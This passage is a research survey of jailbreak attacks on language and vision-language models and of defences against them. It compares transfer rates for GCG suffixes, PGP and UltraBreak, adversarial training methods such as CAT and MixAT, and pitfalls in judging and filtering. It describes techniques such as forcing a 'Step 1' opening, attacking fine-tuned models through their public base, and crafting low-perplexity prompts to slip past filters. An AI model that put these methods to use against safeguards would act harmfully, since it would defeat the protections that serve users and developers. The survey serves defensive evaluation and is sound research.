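Whether a suffix transferred depended more on the target model than on the source model. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, while at least 33% of the suffixes from every source worked on Mistral. DeepSeek was more vulnerable to suffixes from Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 than to its own.

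Eddoubi and colleagues then moved the suffixes to the start of the prompt and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either position. The success rate on Vicuna for suffixes optimised on Llama 2 rose from 24% to 73%. They also optimised tokens for the start of the prompt, and these succeeded on Vicuna between 48% and 54% of the time, whichever other model they were optimised on. These similar rates suggest that almost any odd tokens in front of a request may weaken Vicuna's refusals. A test with random tokens in the same position would show how much the optimisation contributes.

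*Breadth Beats Depth* reports much more transfer. Suffixes optimised with ordinary GCG on Llama 2 7B, for 20 requests at once, succeeded on an average of 52.5% of 200 test requests across seven other models. The paper's broader search raised that average to 69.7%. The rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma 7B.

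However, the prompt also tells the model exactly how to begin its answer, including the words "Step 1". This instruction is itself a jailbreak technique, and it probably accounts for much of the success. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 43.7% of requests on the source model but on more than 70% on Qwen2, Vicuna and Mistral, which would be surprising if the optimised tokens were the main cause. Without such an instruction, Eddoubi and colleagues had a success rate of only 4% when they transferred inputs from Llama 2 to the newer Qwen2.5. The gain from the broader search is more convincing than the absolute rates, because both searches used the same prompt.

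### Models fine-tuned from a public base

Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the resulting weights private. An attacker who knows which public model a company used can use it to develop prompts for attacking the private one. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* with eight public chat models, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets of general instructions, code or school maths. They optimised prompts on the public model and counted a prompt as successful only if it worked on both the public model and the fine-tuned one.

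The table gives average success rates over the five fine-tuned versions of four of these models. PGP (Probe-Guided Projection) is Tan and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack and source | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the fine-tuned model itself | 47.4% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 59.0% |
| GCG on its public base | 24.4% | 9.4% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
| GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together | 40.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
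| PGP on its public base | 69.6% | 62.6% | 75.8% | 86.2% |

Across all eight models, running GCG on the public base model worked between a third and just over half as often as running it on the fine-tuned model. In the third row, transfer depended heavily on ancestry. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2, worked well on other descendants of Llama 2 7B but almost never on descendants of Llama 2 13B.

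PGP searches directly for prompts that will survive fine-tuning. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the public model and records which jailbreak prompts still work on them. A linear classifier then learns to predict this from the public model's internal activations. For Llama 2 7B, its predictions for a fine-tuned model it had not seen were about 75% accurate from the middle layers onwards. The classifier's weights give a direction $u$, and PGP looks for a prompt $x$ that moves the activations $h$ along it from their values for the plain request $x_0$:

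$$[h(x) - h(x_0)] \cdot u$$

A similar term keeps the prompt effective on the public model. The "projection" in PGP's name refers to this inner product, not to returning an input to an allowed set.

The main version of PGP edits whole suffixes by trial and error, and its starting pool can include handwritten jailbreaks, so its lead over GCG doesn't come only from the new objective. A version that uses gradients to choose token swaps gives a fairer comparison. On the descendants of Llama 2 7B, it averaged 56.6%, still more than GCG achieved with the fine-tuned weights.

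PGP also had favourable conditions, because the attacker's copies had been fine-tuned with the same settings as the target. Inherited weaknesses can't explain all of its success, since its prompts often worked more than 60% of the time on models derived from a different public model.

As a defence, Tan and colleagues propose secretly reordering and rescaling the public model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that doesn't change its outputs. This cut PGP's success rate on Llama 2 7B's descendants from 69.6% to 18.2%. Reordering alone shouldn't help, because a hidden unit's position doesn't affect how training changes it, so the fine-tuned model would respond to text the same way with or without reordering. Rescaling can change how training alters the model, so it is the more likely reason for the drop.

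### Images

Image attacks usually succeed on the model used to make them but have been much harder to transfer to others. Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open vision-language models, optimising images on one model or on eight at once. Each image worked on every model used to make it, including with new requests, but on almost no others. Images transferred no better to models that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the source. Optimising an image on eight models took about as many steps as on one, so fooling all eight evidently didn't require a more general pattern.

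Attack images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the responses were, and an image typically reached about 87.5% on the model it was optimized on. On models that started from identical weights but had extra training data, it reached 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% without the attack. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect, and after two more passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Optimizing an image on eight close relatives of a target together worked nearly as well as attacking the target directly, except when the target had gone through an additional training stage.

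Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. The projectors they examined represented the same pictures very differently. When the researchers optimised changes to the vectors after the projector, the attack transferred. Text suffixes optimised on two of these vision-language models also worked on some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

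They conclude that text is the models' shared input, while an image acts more like a change to the internal representation. But pixels are a shared input too, and their proof implies that two models that computed the same function of the pixels would be vulnerable to the same images. So the models must respond differently to optimised images, even if they describe ordinary photographs in the same way. Differences between their projectors are a plausible cause.

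Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, instead blame poor transfer on overfitting to the source model. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly rotates, resizes and moves the adversarial patch during optimisation, so a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions scores badly. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes over fine noise.

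UltraBreak also replaces cross-entropy with a looser objective. At each position, it averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the direction of this average with that of the upcoming target tokens. If the target is "blue", cross-entropy improves only when "blue" becomes more probable, but UltraBreak's score can also improve when "navy" does, because the two embeddings are likely to point in similar directions.

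Cui and colleagues report that images made on a single open model transferred better than those from earlier gradient attacks, in tests that included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because Schaeffer and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy to optimise their images for exact responses, and they said that other methods might transfer.

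## How do defenders use the attack, and what does a failed attack show?

A developer can run a projected gradient attack on their own model to find inputs to train against, and then attack the trained model to see how well it resists. The training follows the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, in which an inner step attacks the input and an outer step updates the weights.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this to chat models. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a compliant answer $\hat{y}$. If $e(x)$ holds the request's embeddings and $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th one, the inner attack is

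$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid e(x) + \delta),$$

and the outer step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, y, \hat{y})}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid e(x) + \delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid e(x) + \delta^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(u, v)}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the compliant answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with message $u$ and reply $v$, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

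Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse cooking questions, and when asked for a pancake recipe, the model starts to give one with probability 0.01. The inner attack changes the embeddings until that probability reaches 0.40, and the weight update then lowers it to 0.30 for the altered input. When the same question comes up again, the attack starts from scratch, because a different change to the embeddings may now raise the probability most.

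The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing down a probability that is already negligible. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this made models refuse harmless requests, so they removed almost all of the term's effect beyond a threshold.

### Why the inner attack uses embeddings

The inner attack has to run throughout training, so the compute it uses matters far more than in a single test. R2D2, an earlier method, trains on suffixes from GCG. Even with only five GCG steps, each adversarial example takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. The embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Over a full training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 166 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), which is about 700 times fewer.

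The trained models were tested on 40 requests from HarmBench. In the table, PAIR is an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
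| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

The inner attack was essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini on refusals without it, GCG's success rate barely changed. On Gemma, the only model they tested this on, one large attack step per example worked about as well as ten small ones.

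Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than four percentage points. But people usually run this test without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message, which can hide refusals. With the template, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before training and 217 afterwards. The R2D2 version refused 308. It also refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

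### Attacking the hidden layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturbed the model's internal activations. They used PGD at four layers, with a separate L2 ball for each, and combined this with embedding attacks. The attack changes only the prompt positions.

On Llama 3 8B, the full method reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. Ordinary refusal training alone reduced it to 3.9%, so most of the drop didn't depend on the inner attack. The inner attack made more difference against PAIR, which succeeded 8.9% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% after the full method.

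The fully trained model still complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues had generated. The Llama 3 model they released did worse on XSTest, a harder test made up of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on a related training method, reports that the released model answered 63.6% of these questions, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama 3.

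### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

There is good reason to doubt that training against embedding attacks protects a model from text attacks. For models of about seven billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move by only 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. A change that small will rarely reach another token's embedding, and it can't add tokens to the prompt. The model therefore trains on almost none of the inputs that a text attack could use, so any robustness to text attacks has to come from generalisation.

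The falls in GCG's success rate show some generalisation. Xhonneux and colleagues also compared several versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They concluded that embedding attacks could be a reliable proxy. But their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with only four data points, and all the versions came from the same model.

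Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with embedding attacks of radius $\epsilon$, the model's worst-case error is at most

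$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. If these stay fixed, a larger training radius lowers the bound.

The theorem does not yet explain robustness to text attacks. Its attacker changes continuous numbers, so the proof does not cover the step from continuous vectors to discrete tokens. The singular values can also change with $\epsilon$, because they come from the matrix that training produces.

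In experiments published in April 2026, Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and attacked each one in six ways. They measured usefulness by having a judge compare each model's answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
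| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Here the robustness did carry over to rewritten prompts, but with a large loss in usefulness. Mistral's answers became so much worse that its low attack success rates may partly reflect a damaged model. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 stayed the most useful, but GCG also still worked best on them.

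The theory suggests keeping the singular values close together, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. On Vicuna, this raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the win rate to 29.7% with little gain in robustness. They also gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 they had used for CAT, which could account for much of the recovery in Vicuna's win rate. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

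### Adding real text to the training

*MixAT* gives the strongest evidence that embedding attacks alone leave gaps. Its training method first rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the embedding attack around the rewritten version. If $R(x)$ contains the embeddings of the rewritten requests, the allowed set is

$$\{\, r + \delta : r \in R(x),\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

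Half the training batches use this set, and the other half use the plain request with an embedding attack.

The paper tested each model with plain requests and six attacks, and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. Every rate below, except those in the last column, comes from 40 requests.

| Model | Training | Broken by at least one attack | GCG success | XSTest questions answered |
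|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100% | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 70.0% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 47.5% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| | MixAT | 25.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| | CAT | 92.5% | 5.0% | 52.4% |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 5.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100% | 70.0% | 98.8% |
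| | CAT | 82.5% | 12.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

CAT made all four models resistant to GCG, but for at least 70% of requests, some attack still produced a harmful answer, usually by rewriting the request in ordinary language. Robustness to embedding changes therefore carries over fairly well to odd suffixes and much less reliably to fluent rewording. After Zephyr was trained on rewritten text alone, the persuasion attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time, but GCG succeeded 55% of the time.

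Combining the two closed most of both gaps, but three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the XSTest questions. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took about eight times as long.

### Why an attack can fail on a weak model

If $\hat{x}$ is the best input an attack finds, then

$$J(\hat{x}) \le \max_{x \in C} J(x).$$

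An attack that succeeds proves that the allowed set contains an input that works. If the attack fails, its best result is only a lower bound on the maximum of its objective, and a better search might find a much higher value.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* how often researchers have mistaken a failed search for a robust model. They got past all 13 of the published defences they tested, most of which were for image classifiers, even though almost all of the original papers had tried attacks designed for their own defence. The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the original ones. In many cases, the original attack had used an objective that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

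Some defences also make the gradient uninformative. One of the 13 defences keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short step away.

Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.44 becomes 0.4, and the slope through the rounding step is zero, so PGD never moves it. But an attacker allowed to change the pixel by 0.03 could raise it to 0.45, which would round to 0.5. A standard remedy is to keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat its output as equal to its input in the backward pass, which gives the attack a usable slope.

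A simple way to check for useless gradients is to remove the limit on how far the attack can move the embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues did this with their trained models, the loss fell to almost zero on every model. The gradients were therefore informative enough to find a successful input, and useless gradients probably don't explain why the models resisted attacks within the limit.

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, are a language-model defence that looked stronger than it was. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and concluded that the original tests may have overestimated the defence's robustness. According to *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an online post, every attack in those tests tried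 to make the model start its response with a particular opening. The defended model was moderately vulnerable to attacks that used a different opening, such as the first item of a numbered list, and highly vulnerable to attacks with an objective based on internal activations. The gains from REINFORCE on the same defence also came from changing the objective.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests exposed flaws in most of the improvised defences that had seemed effective over the previous decade.

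A weak attack is also harmful in training, because the model learns to resist only the inputs that the attack finds. *MixAT* tested generating all the training attacks in advance on the original model instead of updating them during training. At least one attack then succeeded against Llama 3 on 52.5% of requests, up from 25%.

### What a sound test reports

Two tests of the same models can produce opposite rankings. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests against the R2D2 version of Zephyr and 10% against the CAT version. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for the released R2D2 model and 42.5% for the released CAT model. PAIR's success rate depends on which model rewrites the prompts and on chance, so a low rate in one paper is weak evidence of robustness.

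Small implementation details also affect the success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings for the chat template, token filter and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. On Llama 2, mishandling a single whitespace token at the start of the target reduced GCG's success rate by 28%, a mistake that can't be seen in the printed response.

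The number of requests tested limits what a failed attack can show. If an attack fails on all 40 requests in a test, a 95% confidence interval still allows a true success rate of up to 8.8%. If it succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Few papers report these intervals.

Evaluators should also report how much computation the attack used and how the success rate changes with it. If the rate is still rising when the attack stops, the final figure depends as much on the compute limit as on the model's robustness. Restarting from different inputs shows whether one search got stuck, and using several objectives helps catch a defence that blocks only the usual target response, "Sure, here is". Running the same attack on the undefended model also helps, because if it fails there, its failure on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

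The computation budget for an attack should include repeated sampling. Beyer and colleagues moved some computation from optimising the prompt to sampling more responses. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. In other cases, it matched the original success rate with up to 100 times less computation.

### Errors by the judge

Even a success may not be real. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses to attacks that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to this count, but it also says that the number of responses falls steadily from the least harmful grade to the most harmful, which is possible only with the lower figure.)

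Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The selection excluded the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had correctly not flagged, so the result doesn't show that judges are useless in general, but it does make many reported successes doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes in their own results could be false.

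The paper's correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. A reported rate of 60% with a precision of 0.22 becomes 13%. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported rate to last place. That attack had sampled thousands of responses per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake.

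Collecting several flagged responses for each request also helps. At a precision of 0.22, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful is $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or 92%. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real figure would be lower.

None of this corrects for harmful responses that the judge misses. The labelled data can't show how common these misses are, because they include only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. Some of these should be responses that the judge counted as failed attacks, so that the check can catch misses.

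### Perplexity filters

A developer can also block suspicious prompts before the model answers them. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a prompt is and rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold. Gradient attacks often produce gibberish, which tends to score high.

Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, measured how much this depends on the attack. They studied prompts that make models write far too much. When the search turned vectors into text by picking the nearest tokens, the successful prompts had perplexities between about 1,000 and 10 million per character. When a language model generated the text instead, successful prompts had perplexities of 3 to 5, and the search still found them for nine of the ten models. A perplexity filter would easily catch the nearest-token prompts,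 but it could not block the generated ones without also blocking a great deal of normal writing.

A short suffix can also be hard to detect in a long prompt. If 180 ordinary tokens average 3 nats and 20 adversarial ones average 9, the whole prompt averages 3.6 nats. Its perplexity is 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens alone. Scoring short stretches separately makes the suffix easier to detect, but it also flags passwords, serial numbers and fragments of code that users paste in for good reasons.

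False alarms can outnumber attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Out of a million prompts, it flags 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless ones. Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

An attack that ignores a perplexity filter is a poor test of that filter. The attacker can add perplexity to the objective, as GBDA does with its penalty for unlikely text, and search for a prompt that both passes the filter and changes the response.
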